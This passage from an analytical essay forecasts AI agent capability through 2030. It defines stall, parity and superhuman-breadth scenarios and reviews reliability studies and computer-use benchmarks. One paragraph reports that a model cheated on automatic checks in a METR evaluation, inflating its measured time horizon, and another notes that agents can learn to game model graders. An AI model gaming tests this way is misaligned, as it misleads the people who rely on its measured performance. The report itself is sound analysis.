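| Creativity | Producing valuable, new and surprising work | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
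| Metacognition and critical thinking | Judging one's own reasoning and confidence | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and recalling knowledge | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | Interpreting what is in view | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in physical surroundings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

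These scales make a useful checklist, but they can't separate Lazar's scenarios alone. They stop at human equivalence, so an agent that matches people and one that far surpasses them both get a 5. (Hobbs and colleagues therefore write ">5" for superintelligence.) Some scales use average people as the standard and others use experts, an inconsistency that the OECD acknowledges. None of the nine scales measures computer use, which Hobbs and colleagues estimate separately. They estimate that in mid-2030 agents would have a 50% success rate on computer-use tasks that are three minutes long if progress stalls, three hours long if it slows and more than a month long if it continues.

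The OECD also gives two different rules for awarding a level. In one chapter it requires a system to show "most aspects" of a level consistently and reliably, and in another it says that AI at a given level can reproduce all of them. Its experts put language models at the border between levels 2 and 3 for language because the models reasoned poorly and made things up, but they gave the models a 3. Under the stricter rule, the models would probably have got a 2.

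Each rating also describes the best AI of any kind. Creativity is rated 3 because of programs like AlphaZero, which plays board games, while the OECD considers language models typical of level 2. AI could therefore reach level 5 on all nine scales through nine different systems, none of which could do an ordinary job.

### "Every dimension" is stricter than "on average"

Suppose testers score two agents in seven dimensions, with 100 as the human baseline. One agent scores 180 in six dimensions and 60 in social interaction, for an average of about 163. The other scores 105 in all seven. The first agent has the higher average, but only the second exceeds people in every dimension. The first would still need a person to negotiate for it, and that person could notice what it was doing and stop it.

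A single score does not show this. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, but only its separate profile of abilities shows that long-term memory lagged far behind general knowledge. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) comes closer to what Lazar describes because it scores each family of abilities by the agent's worst result on any set of tests in that family, and sets a minimum for every family.

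Requiring an agent to succeed on every dimension creates two problems. With enough dimensions, some person will always beat the agent on one of them, such as finding things in her own filing system, so the list has to be fixed in advance. Measurement error also accumulates across tests. If an agent deserves to pass all seven tests and has a 95% chance of passing each, it will pass all seven only $0.95^7$, or about 70%, of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Testers should therefore repeat any test that an agent narrowly fails.

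### What the definer has to choose

The definitions use 100 categories of paid computer work, such as processing insurance claims, each accounting for about the same number of working hours. To keep the work consequential, the list includes only categories in which an unnoticed mistake usually costs more than paying someone to do the task. Superhuman breadth also requires tests in the first seven of the OECD's dimensions. Omitting the two robotic dimensions is a judgment call, but a reasonable one for agents that act through software. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their requirements too.

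The human baseline for each category of computer work is the median person with at least a year's paid experience in it. These people may use ordinary software but not agents, because a person with an agent will usually do at least as well as the agent alone, so agents might never reach parity with people who use them. Testers should measure this baseline early, since few people may still do the work without agents by 2030.

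Superhuman breadth requires a higher standard than the median. Nobody can check that an agent outperforms everyone alive, but outscoring 99% of a random sample of 300 practitioners would be a demanding but feasible test. Such a sample has a 95% chance of including at least one person from the top 1%.

**Success rate.** In these definitions, an agent is *qualified* in a category of tasks if, with nobody checking, it gets at least as large a share of them right as the median practitioner and its mistakes do no more damage. If practitioners get 96% of claims right, an agent with an 80% success rate makes five times as many mistakes. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines its "Agentic LLM" level partly by 60% success with at least three tools. Observers could apply that threshold consistently, but it is too low to show that an agent is qualified, since no office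 would let an agent with that success rate pay claims alone.

**Cost.** Developers can make an agent more reliable by spending more on each task. If an agent is right 90% of the time, running it five times and taking the majority answer raises that to 99.1%, at five times the cost, provided the mistakes are independent. They usually aren't, so the real gain is smaller. A success rate therefore means little unless the cost is also known. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports the complaint that existing evaluations don't account for differences in cost.

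Only the definition of parity should include a price ceiling, because parity's effect on jobs depends on whether agents are cheaper than people. The definition of a stall should not include one, because an agent that works well at a high price isn't unreliable. Superhuman breadth doesn't need one either, since a government or a company might pay almost anything for a few agents that nobody can outwit.

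The scenarios need specific dates in place of "soon" and "for years". The tests take place every December from 2027 to 2030, and the results of the last one determine whether the outcome counts as parity or superhuman breadth. If agents reach parity in 2028 and then stop improving, the outcome counts as parity.

Lazar describes the agents in his parity scenario as widespread, which suggests defining the scenario by deployment. Morris and colleagues recommend defining AGI by what a system can do, because deployment also depends on legal and social obstacles. The definitions below are also based on capability, and use the cost ceiling to exclude agents that would be too expensive for widespread use.

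Measuring capability still requires realistic conditions. Morris and colleagues estimated that the image generator DALL-E 2 could produce Expert-level pictures but gave most users only Competent ones, because writing good prompts was hard. Testers should therefore give an agent the instructions that an ordinary manager would give a new employee.

### Three definitions

- *Stall:* at every yearly test from 2027 to 2030, fewer than 20 of the 100 categories have any qualified agent, whatever it costs to run.
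- *Computer-use parity:* at the December 2030 test, a single agent is qualified in at least 95 of the 100 categories and costs no more than a practitioner in each of those 95, but no agent meets the definition of superhuman breadth.
- *Superhuman breadth:* at the December 2030 test, a single agent is qualified in at least 95 of the 100 categories, whatever it costs to run, and also outscores 99% of practitioners in each of the seven non-physical dimensions, including on tasks where it has to decide for itself what needs doing.

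No two of these scenarios can both be true. Stall excludes the other two because the number of categories with qualified agents can't be both below 20 and at least 95. The last clause of the parity definition excludes superhuman breadth. A later section covers the outcomes that these definitions leave out, such as agents that qualify in 50 categories.

The numbers 20 and 95 are arbitrary, and someone else might reasonably choose 10 and 90, but forecasters need to choose the numbers before the results come in. Nobody can apply the definitions yet because the tests do not exist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which follows up on the work of Morris and colleagues, finds that existing benchmarks cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

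### Three hard cases

An agent that proves major theorems but makes mistakes on routine web forms can't meet the definition of parity or superhuman breadth, because so many of the 100 categories involve forms. Whether the world is in a stall depends on how many categories agents qualify in. If they qualify in 12, mostly in software, and this lasts through 2030, it is a stall. If they qualify in 35, it is none of the three scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues similarly treat a future in which theorem provers and coding tools advance but agents can't chain tasks together as a variant of Progress Stalls. The word "stall" can apply even when machines settle famous math problems, because the scenario is about work that nobody checks, and a program can check a proof.

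Another agent matches practitioners in 97 categories but costs ten times as much as they do. It is too reliable to count as a stall, and it isn't parity because hardly any employer would replace a clerk with it at that price. Unless it also outscores 99% of people in all seven dimensions, it fits none of the three definitions. Employers might still use it for urgent work at night, or where they can't find staff. The classification also depends heavily on the date. If the agent appears in December 2027 and its cost relative to a practitioner's halves every year, it will cost 1.25 times as much as a practitioner in December 2030 and narrowly miss parity. An analyst who studies fraud instead of employment might drop the cost ceiling and call this parity from the start, since a criminal can afford an expensive agent if the theft is large enough.

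The last agent is qualified in 97 categories and cheaper than people, but the law forbids it to act without a human signature. This counts as parity under these definitions (or superhuman breadth, if the agent passes the other tests), because testers can legally run it on copies of real websites. A definition based on deployment would give a different verdict in each country. It would also prevent forecasters from asking what a ban would do at parity, because the ban would end parity by definition. It is better to treat the law as a background assumption and project parity both with and without the ban. *The OECD AI exposure measure* similarly separates capability from impact. It compares AI's abilities with the requirements of each occupation, while the effects depend on adoption, regulation and social choice. For a college that trains clerks, parity with a ban could look almost exactly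 like a stall until the legislature repealed the ban.

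## The scenario in which agents stall

In a stall, fewer than 20 of the 100 categories of paid computer work have a qualified agent at any of the yearly tests from 2027 to 2030. That could happen even if models keep getting cleverer, as long as nobody can leave them to do important work unsupervised. The simplest cause would be small errors that keep ruining long tasks. Progress could also slow because making models larger brings diminishing gains, training doesn't help with work that a program can't grade, or developers run short of chips, electricity or money.

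### How small errors ruin long tasks

The capability-reliability gap usually grows with the length of the task. Under the assumptions used for the expense report (mistakes are independent and never repaired), an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 steps. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance, though hardly anyone could tell the two agents apart by watching a single step.

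The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life is its 50% time horizon $h$. It completes a task of length $t$ with probability

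$$P = 2^{-t/h}$$

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes.

Measured horizons shrink faster than the model predicts as the required success rate rises. The model puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon.

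In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

$$P = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

where $k = 1$ means a constant failure rate and a smaller $k$ means a rate that falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what this does to an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours.

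| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | 73 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

The last row is very uncertain. Ord points out that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although both fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

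The curve can't show Ord's conclusion that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same kind of curve. For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It completes 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If every task had the same failure rate, it would complete only 20% of eight-hour tasks. It completes more because nearly all its successes at four hours were on the easier tasks.

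If an agent consistently fails at certain jobs, an employer can learn not to give it those jobs, but an employer can't plan around random failures. METR's data suggest that whether an agent succeeds depends largely on the task. According to Zhao, an agent's repeated runs at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally hard when the task is longer. In four preregistered experiments, two open models were less accurate on the same first steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. Longer lists in the prompt seem to explain the largest part of the drop. Multiplying success rates from short tasks can therefore overestimate how well an agent does on long ones.

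The multiplication can also be too pessimistic, because agents do repair mistakes. If an agent errs in 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, which raises its success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Kirgis (2025), in an analysis of 2,184 agent runs, found that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution. (Tasks that allow checking may also be easier in other ways.)

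### What the Princeton reliability study found

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have long argued that benchmarks provide too little information about reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, uses two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the paper uses only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

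The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, injected faults into a fifth of the tool calls, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. They calculated scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and averaged the three into a reliability score between 0 and 1. They scored harmful mistakes separately because an average can hide rare but disastrous ones.

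According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, but reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents handled server errors well, but some did much worse when the researchers merely reworded the request.

Consistency scores are easy to misread because a high score can come from repeated failure as well as repeated success. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. Over five runs, five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The least accurate agent reached 0.80 through repeated failure, ahead of ten of the other fourteen. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than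 they were. Their scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 under that version and from 0.55 to 0.87 after the correction.

The study is good evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy, but not that reliability has stopped improving. The six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable. The worst agent was 0.31 short of a perfect score, and the best was 0.13 short, less than half as far. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and no models from the second half of 2026.

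The results on predictability are more worrying for anyone who hopes to leave agents unsupervised. If an agent gets 90% of claims right and can flag the other 10%, a person needs to check only one claim in ten, but if its confidence carries no information, someone has to check them all. Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at telling which answers are wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at indicating which answers to trust.

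In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern in high-stakes work, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, since a straight line through their results reaches perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Their standard makes sense for an agent that runs an industrial plant, but it is stricter than the definition of a stall used here, which compares agents with practitioners. People typically score only a little above 90% on GAIA.

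### How long unreliability could last if progress continues

In METR's original paper, the 80% horizon doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, every 204 days compared with every 207. If horizons at higher success rates grow at the same pace, agents become reliable at tasks of a given length a fixed time after they first manage them. That delay can be used to estimate how long a stall could last without any break in the trend.

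If an insurance claim takes a practitioner 20 minutes and practitioners get 96% of claims right, an agent needs a 96% horizon of 20 minutes to match them. An agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and $k = 0.6$ has a 96% horizon of a little over 4 minutes, so it needs just over two doublings. At the recent pace of a doubling about every four months, that takes nine months. But office work is messier than METR's tasks. If horizons for office work are 33 times shorter, the smaller of the two ratios Naam estimated for work inside AI companies, the agent needs another five doublings and matches practitioners in the spring of 2029. At the older pace of a doubling every seven months, it matches them in early 2031, just after the last test.

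These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured $k$ or the horizon for insurance claims. But they show that a stall doesn't require progress to stop. A return to the older pace would be enough if most office work is as much harder for agents as Naam's estimate suggests. If office work resembles METR's tasks, a stall would require a much sharper slowdown.

The trend itself is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

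### Smaller gains from larger models

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to the amount of computation used in training, raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. Steady progress from adding computation therefore requires exponentially growing spending. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up this kind of training had levelled off.

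Developers found another source of progress in reinforcement learning, which was easy to expand because it had used so little computing power. If it starts at 1% of the computing power used for training, a hundredfold increase only doubles the total, but the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by another five and a half. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, therefore expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of the computing power. It puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

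This is probably the best argument for a return to the older pace. METR's November update shows no slowdown on tasks that a program can check, but the forecast period has another year left.

### Training that doesn't carry over to hard-to-check work

The reinforcement learning behind much of agents' recent progress needs tasks that a program can grade. For other tasks, developers can pay experts to grade the results, which is slow and expensive, or use another model as the grader. With a model as the grader, the agent may learn to get high scores from the grader instead of doing the job well. Reid and colleagues add that long plans have no correct answer to compare them with, and that an early error affects every later step.

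The November update found the weakness that this argument predicts. The models did badly at designing evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

Some evidence points against a long stall. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, starting from different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in some kind of work are a hundred times shorter but grow equally fast, that work is less than seven doublings behind, or a little over two years at the recent pace. Agents may be improving at hard-to-check work at a similar rate from a lower starting point, or they may hardly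 be improving at all. Only the second possibility would produce a long stall by itself, and one round of METR's judgment tasks can't distinguish the two.

Automatic checks can also teach an agent to cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to the technology news site eWEEK (2026). An employer would have to use the lower figure and would still need somebody to catch the cheating.

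### Limits on data, chips and electricity

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning eases this limit, because the agent produces its own training material by attempting tasks. This works best when a program can check the attempts, so a shortage of text would probably slow progress most on tasks that are hard to check automatically, where agents are already weak.

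Limited supplies of chips and electricity are more likely to slow progress than to stop it. Epoch AI concluded in another 2024 study that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, and that electricity and chip production would be the tightest limits. The International Energy Agency projected in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 that data centres will use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. It says slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are limiting the growth.

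Suppose that half the growth rate in time horizons comes from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power stopped growing, the doubling time would rise from four months to eight. Over four years, horizons would become 64 times longer instead of 4,096 times longer. Researchers also need computing power to find better methods, so the real slowdown would be worse. In the insurance claims example, even an eight-month doubling time would delay a qualified agent until late 2031.

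### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%. That left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres.

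A fall in share prices would affect agents slowly, and only if companies then found it harder to raise money, cancelled data centres and trained smaller models than they had planned. A data centre takes a year or more to build, so even a sharp cut in orders today would have little effect on models before 2028. Existing models would keep working, and companies could go on improving harnesses and scaffolds cheaply.

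So far the fall in share prices is weak evidence for a stall. Newsroom America called Anthropic's recent public share offering a blockbuster, which suggests that investors will still finance the leading developers. Internet use kept growing through the crash that began in 2000, when the Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value. Cancelled data centres, or a large developer postponing its next training run for lack of money, would be much stronger evidence than another bad month for shares.

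### Stalled capability and stalled adoption

Agents could be good enough for a job without anyone using them for it. The law might require a human signature, an insurer might refuse to cover an agent's mistakes, or a company might keep its records in software that agents can't access. The resulting lack of productivity gains could be mistaken for a lack of ability in the agents. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors.

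Unreliable agents can also spread quickly. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to process a claim and 5 to check an agent's work, checking every claim saves almost three quarters of her time, as long as few need redoing. Agents could therefore raise productivity considerably even if they stall, with a person still responsible for every result.

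However, checking can become the bottleneck. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work for weeks on optimisation theory and physical science in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They estimate that reviewing everything the agents produced would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI had to spend over a quarter of the saved time checking the results.

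Testing agents on copies of real work can show which kind of stall is happening, whereas employment and sales figures would be low in either case. If agents match practitioners on these tests and employers still don't use them, legislators should look at liability rules and licensing, and a company waiting for better models would be wasting its time. Each kind of stall can also cause the other. For example, agents that nobody buys bring in no money to train better ones.

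### Earlier predictions that 2026 has overtaken

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time could not be made reliable. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which quickly approaches zero as $n$ grows. In September 2026 about ten thousand OpenAI agents proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the agents produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Even if $e$ were one in a billion, the formula would give them practically no chance of success. The formula fails because agents can drop a bad idea and try another, and because a program can check the final proof.

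This doesn't show that an agent can work alone for weeks on an ordinary job. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and much of a swarm's work consists of attempts that agents can make in parallel. But compounding errors don't set a fixed limit on the length of work that a program can check.

People who thought in late 2024 that progress was ending because larger models brought smaller gains were also wrong. The best agent in METR's original paper had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and less than a year later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The OECD's scenario of stalled progress hasn't happened for software either. Even forecasters who expected growth to continue were too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, and by March she thought her forecasts for software were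 much too conservative.

Some apparent limits came from the test setup. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code, and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on it with a different scaffold. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, also corrected some grading errors and then declared the benchmark solved.

No result from 2026 has refuted the narrower prediction that agents will stay too unreliable to do most consequential work unchecked. The Princeton results and the judgment-task results in METR's update support it, but they don't show whether it will hold until 2030.

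### What would now indicate a stall

At the recent pace, time horizons grow about eightfold in a year. If the 80% horizon did not double during 2027 while developers kept spending more, that would be strong evidence of a slowdown, provided METR had enough long tasks to rule out that its test had become too easy. A flat 50% horizon would be weaker evidence of a stall in reliability, because agents fail about half the tasks of that length.

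For hard-to-check work, the most useful evidence would come from repeating the same tests on new models. If METR's staff still found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful at the end of 2027, after another year of gains in software, the case that training doesn't carry over would be much stronger. The Princeton tests could show whether newer agents have learned to recognise their own wrong answers. Companies' staffing is also evidence, since an insurer that trusted its agents would move people away from checking claims. If an insurer still has a person check every claim in 2029, and its own trials show that the checkers keep finding costly mistakes, the agents are probably stalled in that kind of work, however well they do at mathematics.

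## The scenario in which agents use computers as well as people

Computer-use parity means that one agent can do nearly all paid computer work at least as well as a practitioner, without anyone checking its work and at no greater cost. Nobody has run a test that broad. The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks in which agents operate real software, comparisons of their output with professionals' work, and studies of people who use agents. The results vary widely. In December 2026 the best agents made almost no mistakes on a set of ordinary tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, but the top agent had finished fewer than half the jobs on a benchmark of work that takes a person an hour or two per job.

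### How an agent operates a computer

A computer-use agent works from a picture of the screen, a text description of it, or both. The description may come from a web page's code or from the accessibility tree, a list of buttons, fields and labels that operating systems maintain for software used by blind people. The tree gives the position of each button, so the model doesn't have to find it in a picture. But many programs supply an incomplete tree, and some web pages draw their contents as an image, which leaves nothing useful in the code. A screenshot still works in these cases because it shows what a person would see.

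The model outputs an action. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known benchmark of computer use, actions are short commands in the programming language Python. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks the spot 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. Other commands type text, press keys, drag or scroll, and three more let the agent wait, mark the task as finished or mark it as impossible.

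After every command the model has to process a new screenshot, which takes time and money. Newer harnesses therefore accept several actions at once, but the page may change after the first click and make the rest wrong. An agent can often avoid the interface by writing a program that edits the file directly. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), which compared the two methods on the same office tasks, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 with clicks and keystrokes and $0.94 with code. Either method can count towards parity, since the definition concerns the finished work.

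### OSWorld and the students who set its baseline

Each of OSWorld's 369 tasks runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset after every attempt. An agent might have to duplicate two slides in a presentation or delete a shopping site's cookies. Afterwards a script checks whether the resulting files and settings are right. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes those by recognising that they can't be done.

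The human baseline came from computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the programs before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of just under two minutes. The best model in April 2024, GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree, completed 12.24%. No model working from screenshots alone completed more than 6%.

By October 2025, the best score from Anthropic's models was about 61%, according to AIgazine. General-purpose models passed the students in the first half of 2026, when GPT-5.4 scored 75%, according to Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*. In June, R&D World (2026) reported a score of 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. In August, the top entry on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) was Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a specialised system that scored 90.2%.

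### What OSWorld measures

Epoch AI reviewed each task in the benchmark and found that most are small pieces of larger jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. The median task needs six actions, and only about 12% need more than twenty. An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, and in another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with a script. A higher score may therefore reflect better programming rather than better use of the graphical interface.

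About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the answer key contained the wrong number. In another, the instruction was to zoom out a little, but the script accepted any lower zoom level, however impractical. Many other instructions were ambiguous, so an agent that operates the software perfectly can still fail by guessing the wrong meaning. For example, Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether "align the first textbox" meant moving the box or the text inside it.

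The students' score is a lower standard than "human level" suggests. They were new to the software, whereas parity requires matching people with at least a year's paid experience. Broken tasks and unclear instructions probably lowered their score too. In July 2025 the OSWorld team revised most of the instructions and grading scripts, so recent agents have taken a test with fewer flaws than the students did. Harnesses have also changed. R&D World notes that Anthropic's 2026 figures benefit from a repaired zoom tool and an eightfold increase in the amount of text the model may produce.

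These changes make small differences between scores nearly meaningless, but they can't explain a rise from 12% to 90%. Agents have learned to navigate common programs and carry out short instructions in them. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded the steps as well as the result, using more than 2,800 subgoals, and Claude Opus 5 still scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The original benchmark hardly tests whether agents can do a whole job.

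### Jobs that take an hour or two

In June 2026 the laboratory behind OSWorld released a much harder successor. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the median task in the original. One is a harder version of the expense report. The agent has to follow a guide to an old reimbursement portal, match receipts with bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. Halfway through, a new email changes the task. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the employee can resolve, so the agent should stop and ask a simulated user, who replies.

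A script checks about 27 points per job, and the agent completes the job only if it gets all of them right. The table gives the best result from the original paper, followed by later results from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and from Steel.dev.

| Agent | Jobs completed | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
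| Claude Fable 5.1 (modified tasks and grading) | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The share of jobs completed more than doubled between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and models released since then probably do better. Opus 5's mistakes are also concentrated in certain jobs. It completes 44% of jobs and earns about 60% of the points on the rest, whereas it would complete only about one job in a thousand if it had an independent 78% chance of passing each of 27 checks.

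The models in the original paper forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed instead of asking the user, and didn't verify the result. They rarely failed because they couldn't click a button or write code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the jobs that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any job that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

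Artificial Analysis found much better performance in December, when it tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots, and a program checked the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, losing points mostly on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. Testers tried to find harder versions of the tasks that would fairly separate the top models, but failed.

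The 98% is a share of points, so it is comparable to the 78% on OSWorld 2.0, not the 44%. The rest of the difference arises because Artificial Analysis gave agents a short brief and the files they needed, whereas OSWorld 2.0 scatters information across mailboxes, bank records and old forms. Agents have largely mastered the controls of common office software, but they find it much harder to keep track of a long job in which the instructions leave things out.

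### Comparing agents' output with professionals' work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, measures the quality of an agent's work, regardless of how the agent uses a computer. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's output with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the original study, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases.

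The figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good workers would each score above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons ended in a tie, for example, each would score 55%. The model was therefore more than 2.4 points short of parity. OpenAI's later models scored well above 55%, with GPT-5.2 reaching 70.9% in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 reaching 83% in March 2026.

GDPval is much closer to paid work than OSWorld, but it leaves out a large part of a job. The worker receives a complete task description and all the files, the request never changes halfway through, and the worker hands in the result once. Graders also say which output they prefer, and a preferred report may still contain an error that an employer would regret. Artificial Analysis scores its own test of office work, AA-Briefcase, both by head-to-head comparison and by whether the output meets written requirements. *Anthropic releases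 Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly beats Fable 5.2 in the head-to-head comparisons, 1,800 to 1,785, although Fable meets the written requirements more often.

The newest results on this kind of work mostly rank models against one another. Vellum lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,853 points and Opus 5 at 1,824 on GDPval-AA v2, a later version of the test. These scores don't measure how often a model's work matches a professional's. On a test of business automation that Franzen also reports, the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 53.9%.

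The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects, including animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis, from workers on the platform Upwork. The freelancers had taken a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

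Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% and Manus's 2.5% came within about a month of each other, so progress between the tests can't account for the gap. The freelance projects were longer and required many more video, audio and 3D files, which models of that time handled badly, and a client who needs a working animation can't use one that is only mostly finished. The 2.5% is weak evidence about agents in late 2026, but the comparison shows that results on one kind of office work may not generalise to another. The definition of parity requires success in 95 of 100 categories for this reason.

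### People using agents at work

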